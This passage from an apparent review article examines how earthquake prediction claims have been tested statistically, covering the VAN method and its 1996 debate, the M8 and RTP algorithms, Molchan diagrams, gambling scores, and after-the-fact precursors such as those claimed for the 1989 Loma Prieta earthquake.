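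The telegrams gave the place as a distance and compass direction from a reference point such as Athens. A direction such as "NNW" covers a sixteenth of a circle, so at 300 kilometres the position was uncertain by about 60 kilometres to either side. Twenty of the 29 predictions named two alternative places, each with its own magnitude. Mulargia and Gasperini counted a prediction as a success if either alternative was right.

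The predicted magnitude had a margin of 0.7 either way, so a prediction of M5.0 could match anything from M4.3 to M5.7. With a b-value of 1, earthquakes of M4.3 or more are five times as common as those of M5.0 or more. The telegrams also did not specify a magnitude scale.

In its papers, the group allowed 11 days for an earthquake to follow a single signal, 22 days after a series of signals, and "of the order of 1 month" after a slow change in the electric field. Only one prediction of M5 or more on the list relied on a slow change. An M5.5 earthquake followed a little over 32 days later, and whether it counts as a hit depends on how much longer than a month "of the order of 1 month" allows.

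### From one hit to 28

The group's papers also gave more than one distance limit. Mulargia and Gasperini therefore scored the same 29 predictions under every combination of limits they could find. These are the results when any earthquake within 0.7 of the predicted magnitude counts:

| Time allowed | Within 30 km | Within 120 km |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1 correct | 20 correct |
| 22 days | 4 correct | 28 correct |

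A circle with a radius of 120 kilometres covers about 45,000 square kilometres, a third of the land area of Greece. The catalogue contained 547 earthquakes that matched at least one prediction in magnitude, or about one every two days across the region. A prediction with the widest limits could hardly fail. Burton (1996), in *Dicing with earthquakes*, also criticized how the group specified magnitude and location.

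Mulargia and Gasperini concluded that chance could comfortably explain VAN's success. Their test was unfair to VAN in one respect, however, as their result for earthquakes of M5.8 or more shows. There were five of these, and 18 predictions came close enough in magnitude. If each prediction has an 11-day window in a period of 1,065 days, the number of matches expected by chance is

18 × 5 × 11/1,065 = 0.93

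VAN had two hits within 120 kilometres. With 0.93 hits expected by chance, the Poisson probability of two or more is 24%. But the 0.93 includes earthquakes anywhere in the study region, while VAN's hits also had to be near the predicted point.

Riedel (1996), in *Statistical Tests for Evaluating Earthquake Prediction Methods*, pointed out that they had tested only VAN's timing. He also noticed that many of their tests gave a probability of 0.999 or more, which would mean that VAN had done far worse than random guessing. He thought this was most likely because the catalogue included many aftershocks that VAN had never tried to predict.

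Their most damaging finding, which does not depend on this calculation, came from also looking for earthquakes in the days before each prediction. Within 30 kilometres and 11 days, only one prediction had a matching earthquake after it, but nine had one before it. Within 22 days the numbers were four and twelve. At 120 kilometres the difference nearly disappeared, with 20 matches after and 23 before in the 11-day test.

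At close range, VAN's predictions matched earthquakes that had just happened better than those that followed. This may be because the group had no fixed procedure for deciding which electrical changes were signals, so people may have read the records differently during seismic activity.

### The 1996 debate

In May 1996 *Geophysical Research Letters* published a special section on VAN, edited by Robert Geller of the University of Tokyo, with about twenty articles. *Debate on evaluation of the VAN Method* (Geller, 1996) introduced the section as a debate on the statistical significance of the results and supplied the participants with earthquake tables. They still could not agree on how many earthquakes VAN had predicted.

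VAN had serious statistical evidence in its favour. In *Statistical evaluation of the SES predictions issued in Greece*, Hamada (1993) compared VAN's telegrams with USGS data for January 1987 to June 1989. He found that VAN had predicted six of twelve earthquakes of M5 or more and that half of its predictions were correct. He put the probability gain at about 4 and rejected chance as the explanation with 99.8% confidence.

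Aceves, Park and Strauss (1996), in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog*, compared VAN's predictions with random ones based on the locations and sizes of earthquakes from 1960 to 1985. With a 22-day limit, VAN's success rate was 67.9%, and fewer than 0.06% of the random trials did as well. The random predictions still averaged 37.2%, so it was easy to be right by luck under these limits.

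By contrast, Max Wyss and A. Allmann counted 6 or 11 successes in 23 predictions, depending on the magnitude scale. They put the probability that chance explained the successes at 69% and 96%.

*VAN earthquake predictions* (Kagan, 1996) contains the most useful test for understanding the dispute. Kagan used the group's latest rules, kept the 28 predictions of M5 or more that had a definite time limit, and allowed a location error of up to 100 kilometres. Seven earthquakes counted as hits. To estimate how many to expect by chance, he kept the place and magnitude of every earthquake in the Greek catalogue but gave each a random time, and repeated this a million times. The trials averaged 3.26 hits, and 3.6% of them had seven or more, so VAN's result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

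Kagan questioned the pass, partly on the grounds that the group had adjusted its rules after seeing the results. The method had at least six adjustable numbers, nearly as many as it had hits. In *Reply to “A few considerations for ascribing statistical significance to earthquake predictions”*, Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996) denied this. They said the group had published the limits a year before the test period and had extended the time limit afterwards for only two of 25 successes, both cases where it had recognized beforehand that it was dealing with a series of signals rather than a single one.

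Those two may well be the predictions of September 1988, the only two of Kagan's hits with a 22-day limit. An M5.5 earthquake followed the first after 21.5 days, and an M6.0 followed the second after 16.5 days. Both would have been misses under the 11-day limit, which would leave VAN with five hits.

### Hits that follow other hits

The other reason for doubt was that earthquakes cluster. On 15 May 1988 the group predicted an M5.3 near the island of Kefalonia. An M5.8 struck on 18 May and an M5.5 on 22 May, both about 50 kilometres from the predicted point. On 30 May the group predicted an M5.4 at the same point, and earthquakes of M5.0 followed on 2 and 6 June. The June earthquakes were two more hits, but anyone who had felt the ones in May could have guessed that more were likely.

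Kagan tried to remove such cases by deleting earthquakes that closely followed others nearby. He also dropped predictions made within 11 days of the previous one. The result depended on how strictly he filtered the catalogue:

| What Kagan tested | Hits | Expected by chance | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN, Greek catalogue | 7 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| VAN, USGS catalogue | 6 | not given | 10–12% |
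| VAN, light filter for aftershocks | 6 | 2.5 | 3.3% |
| VAN, stricter filter | 3 | 2.1 | 35% |
| An automatic alarm after every M5 or larger | 7 | 2.2 | 0.4% |

The bottom row shows an automatic alarm strategy that uses no electrical signals. Kagan declared an alarm after each of the 46 earthquakes of M5 or more in the catalogue, with a longer and wider alarm after a larger earthquake. The alarm lasted about 15 days and reached 29 kilometres after an M5, and lasted 33 days and reached 46 kilometres after an M5.5. This strategy had as many hits as VAN and did better on the test.

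The group's strongest reply was that Kagan's alarms predicted almost nothing but aftershocks, while most of VAN's successes were mainshocks. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996) argued this in *Reply to “VAN earthquake predictions”* and added that Kagan had left out several of those successes. Correctly predicting a mainshock is more useful than correctly predicting an aftershock, because people are already on their guard after a mainshock.

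*Reply to “Statistical tests of VAN earthquake predictions”* also objected to the filtering, saying that it deleted successful predictions of mainshocks and turned other successes into failures. Kagan's stricter filter did delete the M6.0 of 16 October 1988, the largest earthquake among his seven hits, because the M5.5 had struck about 16 kilometres away 24 days earlier. The 33-day alarm that Kagan's rule would have declared after the M5.5 would easily have covered the M6.0, even if deleting it seems harsh on VAN.

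Three of the seven hits survived the stricter filter, compared with an expected 2.1, and these numbers are too small to settle the dispute. Kagan accepted that electrical signals might precede some earthquakes, but he thought any connection must be weak.

Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical Tests of VAN Earthquake Predictions*, concluded that seismologists needed a general strategy for judging predictions. Varotsos and Lazaridou agreed and asked for an evaluation of the full nine years from 1987 to 1995. A longer record would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides could not agree on which earthquakes VAN had predicted. For 1990 to 1992, Mulargia and Gasperini credited VAN with predicting 2 of 16 earthquakes, while the group claimed 8 of 20. Jackson and Kagan were still rebutting the group's claims in *VAN method lacks validity* (1998).

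### Why shuffling the catalogue rewards late predictions

Many tests of earthquake predictions use a null hypothesis in which the alarms stay fixed and the earthquakes happen at random times. Some also spread the earthquakes evenly over the map. Others, like Kagan's first test, keep the real locations and randomize only the times, which is fairer because earthquakes are far more common on some faults than on others.

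All these versions break up the clusters. Suppose a town has ten pairs of earthquakes in ten years, and the second earthquake of each pair comes within five days of the first. Someone declares a five-day alarm after every earthquake. The alarms score ten hits, one for the second earthquake of each pair, and cover at most 100 days out of about 3,650, or 2.7% of the time. If a tester leaves the alarms in place and scatters the 20 earthquakes at random over the ten years, about half an earthquake falls inside the alarms on average. The chance of ten or more hits is less than one in a billion.

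The test correctly shows that the alarms and earthquakes are related. They are related because each alarm began just after an earthquake, and earthquakes were already known to cluster. The test also creates an impossible situation, because the alarms in the scattered catalogue keep their old dates although the earthquakes that prompted them have moved. A real forecaster using this rule would have declared different alarms in that catalogue.

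The same thing can happen when a forecaster uses no explicit rule. If a recent earthquake makes someone even slightly more likely to notice a signal or send a telegram, the predictions will tend to come when more earthquakes are likely. Comparing the predictions with randomly timed earthquakes will then make the signal seem to carry information that came from the earlier earthquakes.

### Luen and Stark's experiment

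The rule that Luen and Stark tested shows how large this effect can be. After every earthquake of M5.5 or more, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres.

A rule like this could succeed just by predicting the aftershocks of large earthquakes. To exclude most of these, Luen and Stark counted an earthquake as a success only if it was at least as large as every earthquake within 50 kilometres in the previous 21 days. This restriction reduced the number of earthquakes the alarms caught from 320 to 85, or about 4% of the 2,013 earthquakes of M5.5 or more from 2000 to 2004.

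They compared this with 1,000 catalogues in which they had shuffled the dates, and repeated the test with a threshold of M5.8 and with data for 2004 alone:

| Period and threshold | Earthquakes | Successes | Most in 1,000 shuffles | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004, M5.5 | 2,013 | 85 | 48 | below 0.001 |
| 2000–2004, M5.8 | 996 | 29 | 19 | below 0.001 |
| 2004, M5.5 | 445 | 30 | 28 | below 0.001 |
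| 2004, M5.8 | 207 | 7 | 10 | 0.041 |

The P-value is the share of shuffled catalogues in which the alarms did at least as well as in the real one. All four results are significant at the usual 5% level, three of them by a wide margin. The alarms in the main experiment covered at most 0.036% of the space and time under study, which makes the 85 successes look even more impressive.

Yet the rule relies only on the tendency of earthquakes to cluster. It produced an alarm for each of 2,013 earthquakes, and at least 1,900 of those alarms did not lead to any of the 85 successes. A method can therefore have a P-value below 0.001 and still give the public almost no information beyond what is in a list of recent earthquakes.

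### Comparing a method with a simple rule

Luen and Stark propose keeping the real earthquake catalogue unchanged and testing whether the method predicts the earthquakes in it better than a simple rule does. They compare this to judging a weather forecaster against the rule that tomorrow will be rainy if today is. A forecaster who cannot beat that rule adds little, even if the forecasts do much better than random guesses.

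The two sets of alarms should cover the same amount of space and time, because a method can always gain hits by declaring more alarms. If the simple rule produces too many, a tester can use a version that Philip Stark suggested in the VAN debate, tossing a weighted coin after each earthquake and declaring an alarm only if it lands heads.

This adjustment matters for VAN because Kagan's rule needed 46 alarms to get its seven hits, whereas VAN made 28 predictions, or 43 if each alternative place counts separately. If alarms were dropped at random, Kagan's rule would keep an average of about four hits with 28 alarms left, and six or seven with 43. However, Kagan's alarms covered less of the space and time in which earthquakes usually happen, so only 2.2 hits were expected by chance, compared with 3.3 for VAN. The gain, or ratio of actual hits to hits expected by chance, was about 3.2 for Kagan's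 rule and about 2.1 for VAN.

One fair objection to this remedy is that Kagan chose the size of his alarms after trying several values on the same catalogue, which gave his rule an advantage of its own. A tester should fix the rule beforehand or set it using earlier earthquakes. Another objection is that the comparison gives no P-value. If a method scores nine hits and the simple rule seven, the tester still has to decide whether the two extra hits could be luck, which again requires some model of chance. Luen and Stark are reluctant to rely on such models because there are too few large earthquakes to show which model is right.

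The group's point about mainshocks also applies here, because two methods with the same number of hits may predict different earthquakes. A method that predicts earthquakes with no earlier earthquake nearby would be valuable even if it had fewer hits. A tester could score such earthquakes separately, but VAN's list is too short for that to give a clear answer. ETAS is a stronger comparison than any fixed alarm because it gives a probability for every place and day.

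### Natural time

Since 2001 the group has tried to narrow its time window with a method called natural time analysis. It replaces the clock with the order of events. In a series of N earthquakes, the k-th has the natural time χₖ = k/N, whether it came a minute or a month after the one before, as *Investigation of the seismicity after the initiation of a Seismic Electric Signal* (2008) explains. Each earthquake also has a weight pₖ, its share of the total energy released so far. The key quantity is the variance of natural time with these weights:

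κ₁ = Σ pₖχₖ² − (Σ pₖχₖ)²

The group first applies this to the electrical record to decide whether a series of signals is genuine. If it is, they follow the small earthquakes in the area where they expect the mainshock and recalculate κ₁ after each one. When κ₁ settles at about 0.070, they take the area to be in a critical state and expect the mainshock within a few days to about a week.

For a long series of equal earthquakes, κ₁ is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the latest earthquake releases nearly all the energy, κ₁ is close to zero. A value of 0.070 is therefore not extraordinary in itself. The method's usefulness depends on how often κ₁ reaches 0.070 without a large earthquake following.

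The group's best-known success came in 2008. It posted a report on 1 February, and a newspaper covered the report on the 10th. On the 14th an M6.9 earthquake, Greece's strongest between 1983 and 2011, struck the south-west of the country. Gerassimos Papadopoulos, a Greek seismologist, complained that the group's reports were confusing and ambiguous and that none of its claimed successes was justified. Uyeda and Masashi Kamogawa defended the prediction in the same issue of the journal Eos.

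The group counted seven mainshocks of M6 or more in and around Greece from 2001 to 2010. At that rate, the chance of one in any two weeks is about 2.6%. One match at those odds is interesting, but it means less if the group issued many other reports in those years.

The group's scoring of later reports shows how easily the count of successes can grow. *Effect of significant data loss on identifying electric signals that precede rupture* (2010) includes notes the group added as events unfolded. In April 2010 the group reported signs of a critical state in an area whose northern edge lay at 39.0° N. Three months later an M5.6 earthquake struck at 39.3° N, more than 30 kilometres beyond that edge. In the next note, the group described it as "very close to the northeastern edge of the predicted area". A later note reported an M4.8 earthquake inside another study area. At the rates of the late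 1980s, an earthquake of that size strikes somewhere in the Greek region about every three weeks.

An international commission on earthquake forecasting concluded in 2011 that it could not validate VAN's claimed ability to predict earthquakes. A 2020 review by Daniel Helman found that the updated method produced too many false positives to be usable. The VAN group replied that he had misunderstood the method. Its members have also published their own tests, including one in 2018 that found the electrical signals informative far beyond chance.

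They now also argue that fluctuations in κ₁, calculated over a moving window of earthquakes, reach a minimum a few months before a large earthquake, just as the electrical signals begin. *Seismic Electric Signals* (2016) uses this to defend a physical link between the signals and seismicity. The group searched Japanese data from 1984 to 2011 after the earthquakes had happened and found such minima before every earthquake of M7.6 or more, with the deepest about two months before Tohoku.

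*Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) describes other retrospective tests that weigh hits against false alarms, but still lists VAN's statistical significance and unclear rules as controversial. Natural time analysis uses recent earthquakes as its input, so even a prospective test with fixed rules would need to compare it with a forecast based only on how earthquakes cluster.

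## The M8 and RTP algorithms: alarms from patterns of smaller earthquakes

VAN's predictions depended on people judging which electrical changes were signals. From the 1980s, the Russian geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok and his colleagues in Moscow instead wrote computer programs that search ordinary earthquake catalogues for certain patterns among smaller earthquakes and produce an alarm wherever those patterns appear.

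Two of these programs, M8 and Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP), became well known. M8 gives five-year alarms for the world's largest earthquakes. RTP gives alarms lasting about nine months for large earthquakes in a few regions, including California and Japan. Outsiders can score both programs' records, but the scores depend heavily on a handful of earthquakes.

### How M8 produces an alarm

M8 takes its name from its original target, earthquakes of M8 or more. Kossobokov and Shchepalina (2020), in *Times of Increased Probabilities for Occurrence of World's Largest Earthquakes*, describe a procedure with roughly these steps:

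1. Cover the world's main earthquake belts with 262 overlapping circles, each with a radius of 667 kilometres. Every circle averages more than 16 earthquakes of M4 or more a year, not counting aftershocks.
2. Separate the aftershocks in the catalogue from the mainshocks.
3. Calculate four quantities for each circle: how many mainshocks there have been recently, whether their number is accelerating, how concentrated they are, and the largest number of aftershocks that followed any one of them.
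4. If these quantities become extremely large together, declare a five-year alarm for the circle.
5. Repeat the calculation every January and July with the latest data.

The M8 algorithm is based on the idea that a network of faults becomes unstable as a large earthquake approaches, so small earthquakes become more frequent and set off more aftershocks. A separate version for earthquakes of M7.5 or more uses smaller circles, with a radius of 427 kilometres, on the assumption that a smaller earthquake affects a smaller area beforehand.

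### The test and the claim of 1999

In 1988 NEPEC recommended that the USGS test M8 systematically. Vladimir Kossobokov, who had developed the program with Keilis-Borok, designed the test with two USGS scientists. They fixed the settings and published the code in advance because studies of past earthquakes are "notoriously subject to success-enhancement through hindsight" (Healy and Kossobokov, 1992, *A test to evaluate the earthquake prediction algorithm, M8*).

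The early results justified caution about M8. Kossobokov, Healy and Dewey (1997), in *Testing an earthquake prediction algorithm*, report that M8 would have predicted eight of ten strong earthquakes between 1985 and mid-1991, a result that only 2.87% of random trials matched. In the first four years of the real test, it predicted five of nine, which 53% of random trials matched.

The results for the largest earthquakes looked much better. *Testing earthquake prediction algorithms* (Kossobokov, Romashkova and colleagues, 1999) reports that all five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more that struck the test area around the Pacific from 1992 to 1997 fell within M8 alarms. They also ran a second program, MSc, which shrinks each alarm to a smaller area but misses some earthquakes. Four of the five fell within the smaller areas.

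To find out how likely this was by chance, they needed to know how much space and time the alarms covered. They measured space by the number of past earthquakes there rather than in square kilometres, so an alarm for a quiet patch of ocean counted for less than one for the coast of Japan. At any moment, the alarms' share was the number of past earthquakes inside the alarm areas divided by the number in the whole test area. Averaged over the six years, the share was 36% for M8 and 18% for M8 with MSc.

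If the alarms had no connection with the earthquakes, each earthquake would have a 36% chance of falling inside an M8 alarm. The chance of doing at least as well as each program did is then

M8, five of five: 0.36⁵ = 0.6%

M8 with MSc, at least four of five: 5 × 0.18⁴ × 0.82 + 0.18⁵ = 0.45%

Both are below 1%, so Kossobokov and colleagues reported significance "beyond 99%". The arithmetic is right, but it rests on five earthquakes and ignores clustering, as many of the VAN tests did. A small revision to the catalogue can also change the result. The list in *Earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) has only four earthquakes for these years because it omits one near Iturup in the Kuril Islands, which the catalogue listed as M8.0 until 1997 and then lowered to M7.9. Four hits out of four would happen by chance 1.7% of the time.

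M8 predicted 10 of the 19 earthquakes of M7.5 or more, with alarms covering 40% of the total. Random alarms with the same coverage would predict at least as many about 19% of the time.

### The Molchan diagram

The Molchan diagram, named after the mathematician who developed it, shows how many earthquakes a method misses and how much alarm it needs. One axis is the fraction of earthquakes missed, n. The other is the fraction of space and time under alarm, τ, weighted by the base rate. A perfect method would be at the corner where both are zero. A permanent alarm everywhere has n = 0 and τ = 1, and a method that never raises an alarm has n = 1 and τ = 0. Random guessing falls, on average, on the straight line between those two points, where

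n + τ = 1

Without the weighting, an alarm could appear skillful just by covering the most active area. Suppose that the north of a country makes up 20% of its area but has 80% of its earthquakes. If a permanent alarm for the north catches eight of the next ten earthquakes, n is 0.2. If τ were the share of the area, it would also be 0.2, and the sum of 0.4 would look like great skill. Weighted by the base rate, τ is 0.8 and the sum is 1, which is no better than guessing.

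Now suppose the alarm for the north is on only half the time, and six of the ten earthquakes occur while it is on. Then n and τ are both 0.4, and their sum is 0.8. The method has caught six earthquakes, while guessing would catch four on average. But with only ten earthquakes, guessing would catch six or more about 17% of the time, so a point below the line is not enough to establish skill.

In 2003 Warner Marzocchi and colleagues said that Kossobokov's group had underestimated the coverage of M8's alarms by using small earthquakes to represent where large ones happen. Molchan and Romashkova checked this for the alarms from 1985 to 2009 and found coverage of 36.2% using earthquakes of M4 or more and 36.3% using those of M7.5 or more. This answers the objection for these alarms, though the second figure relied on only 238 earthquakes.

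### M8's later record

Molchan and Romashkova, who worked at the same Moscow institute as Kossobokov, examined M8's real-time predictions from 1992 to 2009. M8 predicted 10 of the 18 earthquakes between magnitude 8.0 and 8.5, with alarms covering about 32.5% of the total, which gives n + τ = 0.77 on the diagram. They put the probability of doing this well by chance at 3.7%, or up to 6.4% allowing for uncertainty in the base rates. One more earthquake would have changed the 6.4% to 3.8% if M8 had predicted it, or to 9.4% if it had not.

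The result also depends on the upper magnitude limit, which the original test did not clearly specify. Raising it from M8.5 to M8.7 adds one hit and two misses, and increases the probability from 3.7% to 4.7%. Both limits exclude the 2004 Sumatra earthquake. Molchan and Romashkova explain that the circles are too small for an earthquake of that size, since by the same scaling an M9 would need an alarm area comparable to a hemisphere.

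Most of the evidence for M8 up to 2009 came from the early years. With the limit at M8.7, M8 predicted all four of the listed earthquakes up to 1997 but only 7 of the 17 after that. If the alarms still covered about 32.5%, random guessing would predict at least 7 of those 17 roughly 30% of the time.

The record later improved. By April 2019, Kossobokov and Shchepalina counted 15 hits among 25 earthquakes since 1992, with alarms covering 28% of the total. The probability of doing that well by chance is less than 0.1%. M8's probability gain is 0.60/0.28, or about 2.1. With MSc, 9 of the 25 earthquakes fell inside alarms covering 13% of the total, a gain of 2.8. These counts exclude the M8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010 and the M9.1 Tohoku earthquake in 2011, which both struck inside alarms but were above the magnitude limit.

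The significance of M8's results is less secure than it looks because it depends on which earthquake catalogue is used. In 2013 USGS stopped updating the catalogue chosen for the test, so the testers had to switch to another. For 1985 to 2013, the two catalogues listed almost the same number of earthquakes in the M7.5 range, 136 and 137, but only 110 appeared in both. When the testers checked their results using the new catalogue for the whole period since 1985, the probability of getting M8's results for the largest earthquakes by chance rose from 0.06% to 1.8%.

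M8 therefore probably has some skill compared with a constant base rate, but it is much less clear what anyone should do with an alarm. In 26 of the 36 half-years from 1992 to 2009, no earthquake between M8.0 and M8.5 struck anywhere in the combined alarm areas. Molchan and Romashkova concede that "it is rather hard to find a user" for alarms 1,300 kilometres across.

Kossobokov and Shchepalina disagree, citing a 2012 study of the alarm in force before the Tohoku earthquake. The study calculated that raising the sea wall at the Fukushima nuclear plant would have been worth the cost, but strengthening road tunnels and slopes would not. An alarm that roughly doubles the probability of an earthquake can change such a decision, but only if the case for building the wall was already fairly strong.

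### How RTP works

RTP aims to give a shorter warning for a smaller area. Shebalin, Keilis-Borok and colleagues (2005), in *Short-term earthquake prediction by reverse analysis of lithosphere dynamics*, explain the method:

1. Remove aftershocks and look for pairs of earthquakes that are close in both time and place. The allowed distance is greater for larger earthquakes.
2. Join these pairs into chains. In southern California, a chain needs at least six earthquakes of M2.9 or more, each within 20 days of a neighbour, and must stretch at least 175 kilometres.
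3. Look back over the previous 6 or 24 months in the area around the chain for eight patterns. These include more frequent earthquakes, tighter clusters and a growing share of larger magnitudes.
4. Count how many of the patterns appeared. If there were enough, declare an alarm around the chain for nine months, and extend it if the chain keeps growing.

The method is called "reverse" because it finds the most recent sign first and then searches for earlier ones. Up to 90% of the chains have no large earthquake soon afterwards, and the earlier patterns are supposed to filter out these false alarms. The program compares these patterns with 64 thresholds that its developers set using past earthquakes, so only its performance on later earthquakes can show whether the filter works.

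### Two successes in 2003 and a failure in 2004

RTP became famous after two earthquakes in 2003. An M8.3 struck off the Japanese island of Hokkaido on 25 September, and an M6.5 struck near San Simeon in central California on 22 December. Both were in areas the researchers had identified beforehand.

Shebalin and colleagues say they predicted these earthquakes six to seven months in advance, but the lead time depends on whether it is counted from the start of the alarm or from the first report of it. The Japanese alarm began on 27 March, when the chain was complete, but the researchers first reported it on 2 July, 12 weeks before the earthquake. They described the Californian chain in a letter to a group of experts on 21 June, six months before San Simeon.

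The wording of these documents caused a bigger problem. Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, found that the July report had presented the Japanese chain as a successful "prediction" of an earthquake that had already happened in May. The report gave no end date or magnitude range for a future earthquake. The Californian letter didn't give a time window or define the target earthquake, and it used phrases such as "preparing for a major earthquake".

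The next Californian alarm was for an earthquake of M6.4 or more in the south of the state by 5 September 2004. None occurred. Zechar and Zhuang put the chance of a hit by luck at 9%. This single failure is weak evidence against RTP, because its developers claimed only that each prediction had a better than even chance of coming true.

*Results of the first 3.5 years of the experiment*, Shebalin and Keilis-Borok's own tally (2007), lists four correct predictions out of ten, compared with 1.09 expected by chance. One of the four went on record only after the earthquake, because of a technical delay. Without that prediction, the chance of doing as well by luck would be about 10%. The paper also describes three of the false alarms as possible near misses, two of them because an earthquake struck just outside the alarm area. Counting those two fairly would also require enlarging the alarm areas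 when calculating the chance of a hit.

### The gambling score

Zechar and Zhuang wanted a score that gives more credit for a difficult prediction than for an easy one. In the gambling score, which Jiancang Zhuang had developed, a forecaster bets one point on each alarm. A false alarm loses the point. A hit wins

(1 − p)/p

where p is the probability of a hit at the base rate. At these odds, someone with no skill should break even in the long run.

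For example, suppose a forecaster issues five alarms, each with a 20% chance of a hit, and one succeeds. The forecaster wins 0.8/0.2 = 4 points for the hit and loses 4 for the false alarms, so the total is zero. If the successful alarm had only a 5% chance, the forecaster would win 0.95/0.05 = 19 points for it and the total would be 15, so a single unlikely hit can outweigh a long series of failures.

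They applied this to all 29 RTP alarms issued from 2003 to 2009. On a generous reading there were six hits:

| Alarm area and earthquake | Chance of a hit | Points for a hit | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, September 2003 | 29% | 2.4 | No end date or magnitude range |
| California, December 2003 | 2.3% | 43.1 | No time window or defined target |
| Italy and nearby, 2004 | 18% | 4.7 | M5.7 on one scale, but M5.2 on the scale named in the alarm |
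| Japan, August 2005 | 2.6% | 37.4 | Declared after the earthquake |
| Kuril Islands, November 2006 | 16% | 5.2 | None |
| North Pacific, December 2007 | 6.4% | 14.7 | None |

The six hits gained about 107.4 points and the 23 false alarms lost 23, for a total of +84.4. On a strict reading, Zechar and Zhuang excluded three of the four disputed alarms and counted the Italian one as false. This gave two hits in 26 alarms and a total of −4.15.

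To judge these totals, they simulated a million gamblers who bet for or against each alarm at random, using its base-rate probability. Fewer than 0.009% of the gamblers beat RTP on the generous reading, but about 94% beat it on the strict reading. They concluded that RTP showed significant skill if the disputed alarms counted and was marginally unsuccessful if they did not.

Most of the difference comes from the San Simeon letter. Counting it as a hit raises the strict total from −4.15 to about +39, while adding only the Hokkaido hit leaves the total below zero. The strict reading is the better guide because it excludes warnings that had no end date, and so could never be proved wrong, and warnings issued too late to be useful. Based on the probabilities for RTP's 26 alarms, 1.95 hits would be expected by chance, and RTP had two.

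Even six hits in 29 alarms is far below what RTP's developers expected, which was that more than half would succeed. Six of the 29 alarms began the day after another in the same region ended, so they may be extensions of earlier alarms. Not counting them separately would still give only six hits in 23, or 26%.

The gambling score was also lenient in that it took no points from RTP for the seven target earthquakes that struck the test regions outside any alarm, including the one at L'Aquila, Italy, in April 2009. Zechar and Zhuang reasoned that RTP's developers had never said these places were safe. But a method meant to warn people of large earthquakes should also be judged on the ones it misses, as it would be on a Molchan diagram.

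### Objections to the gambling score

Molchan and Romashkova (2010) replied in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* that the score gives too much weight to hits in places with a very low base-rate probability. These probabilities are also the hardest to estimate, because few or no large earthquakes have struck those places before.

The San Simeon hit and the Japanese hit of 2005 supply 80 of the 84 points in RTP's generous total. If each hit counts as one instead, the generous reading gives six hits against an expected 2.3, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. That is still unusual, but much less so than the 0.009% from the simulation.

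Molchan and Romashkova also objected that the simulation varied the bets but kept the earthquakes fixed. It therefore tested whether RTP had done better than gamblers who randomly reversed some of its alarms, not how often earthquakes at random times would have fallen inside those alarms. They considered any statistical test of RTP premature because there were so few earthquakes.

They then scored M8 with several versions of the gambling score, treating each half-year's alarm areas as one bet on an earthquake and the remaining areas as a bet against one. The probability of doing as well by chance ranged from about 1.5% to 4.7%. In one experiment, lowering the base-rate probability of a single successful alarm from 15% to 5% was alone enough to reduce the chance probability from 4.75% to 0.95% under Zechar and Zhuang's version.

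Zechar and Zhuang (2014), in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts*, acknowledged the problem and gave RTP as an example. They proposed scoring forecasts as competing bets, with the pot divided according to the probability each forecast gave to what happened. With two forecasts, neither can win more than one point per bet, so one lucky hit cannot decide the result. This works only if several forecasters state probabilities for the same places, dates and magnitudes, but no other method was making predictions in RTP's format.

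## Signals found in past data: Loma Prieta 1989, satellite positioning and machine learning

M8 and RTP were meant to produce alarms before an earthquake, but most reported precursors are found afterwards. Someone looks through old records, finds something unusual in the hours or weeks before a large earthquake, and suggests that it was a warning. This is a sensible way to find ideas to test, but any long record has unusual stretches, and some will come just before an earthquake by chance.

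### The forecasts of Loma Prieta

The M6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake struck the mountains south of San Francisco on 17 October 1989 and killed 62 people. The Los Angeles Times ran an early story titled *Scientists Last Year Had Pinpointed Tuesday’s Site as Likely to Be Jolted*. The official 1988 forecast had given a 30% chance over 30 years, or about 1.2% in any one year. That could help engineers decide which bridges to strengthen first, but it gave no reason to expect an earthquake in 1989.

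Later descriptions make the forecast look better than it was. The forecast was for an M6.5 on a stretch that overlapped only half the rupture, but USGS's *Earthquake Occurrence*, a summary of research on the earthquake, describes a 30% chance of an M7 on a segment that roughly matched the rupture.

In *Forecasts of the 1989 Loma Prieta, California, Earthquake* (1998), Ruth Harris of the USGS collected 26 earlier forecasts that might apply to the earthquake, from 18 papers going back to 1910. She found that several covered the right magnitude and at least one had roughly the right rupture length. None was specific enough for a rigorous test. The closest had windows of ten or twenty years, and some forecasts covered most of California.

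Keilis-Borok's group alone had four versions of an M8 alarm for the area:

| Magnitude | Area | End of the window |
|---|---|---|
| M7.5 or more | Most of California and half of Nevada | End of 1988 |
| M7.5 or more | Central California | July 1992 |
| M7.0 or more | Central California | July 1989 |
| M7.0 or more | Central California | 1990 |

Only the last version fits, and only on the surface-wave scale, which puts the earthquake at magnitude 7.1. The moment scale, which is now standard, puts it at 6.9.

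Seismologists also disagree about whether anyone had forecast this earthquake. Most forecasts were for the two sides of the San Andreas fault to slide past each other horizontally. In 1989 one side also rode up over the other, and the slip was much deeper than expected, as Harris explains in her USGS version of the review, *The Loma Prieta, California, Earthquake of October 17, 1989* (1998). Some therefore argued that nobody had foreseen it, but Harris notes that the earthquake seems to have released much of the horizontal strain built up since 1906.

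Harris looked for forecasts about a place where an earthquake had already happened, so the number of forecasts is not evidence of skill. To judge the forecasters, someone would also have to collect their forecasts for places where no earthquake happened, as Kagan and Jackson did for the seismic gaps around the Pacific.

### The Corralitos magnetic signal

Antony Fraser-Smith of Stanford University and his colleagues had a magnetometer running at Corralitos, 7 kilometres from the Loma Prieta epicentre. Its wire coils produced small voltages when the Earth's magnetic field changed, and a computer converted these into half-hourly averages for nine frequency bands between 0.01 and 10 hertz.

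After the earthquake, the team went through the record and found a series of changes:

- From 12 September, noise increased in two neighbouring bands.
- On 5 October it increased in all nine.
- During the last day it fell in some of the higher bands.
- Three hours before the earthquake it jumped again, to about thirty times its normal level in the lowest band.

The team had seen no similar signal in two years of operation, and a similar instrument 54 kilometres away did not record it. The signal became the most frequently cited magnetic precursor.

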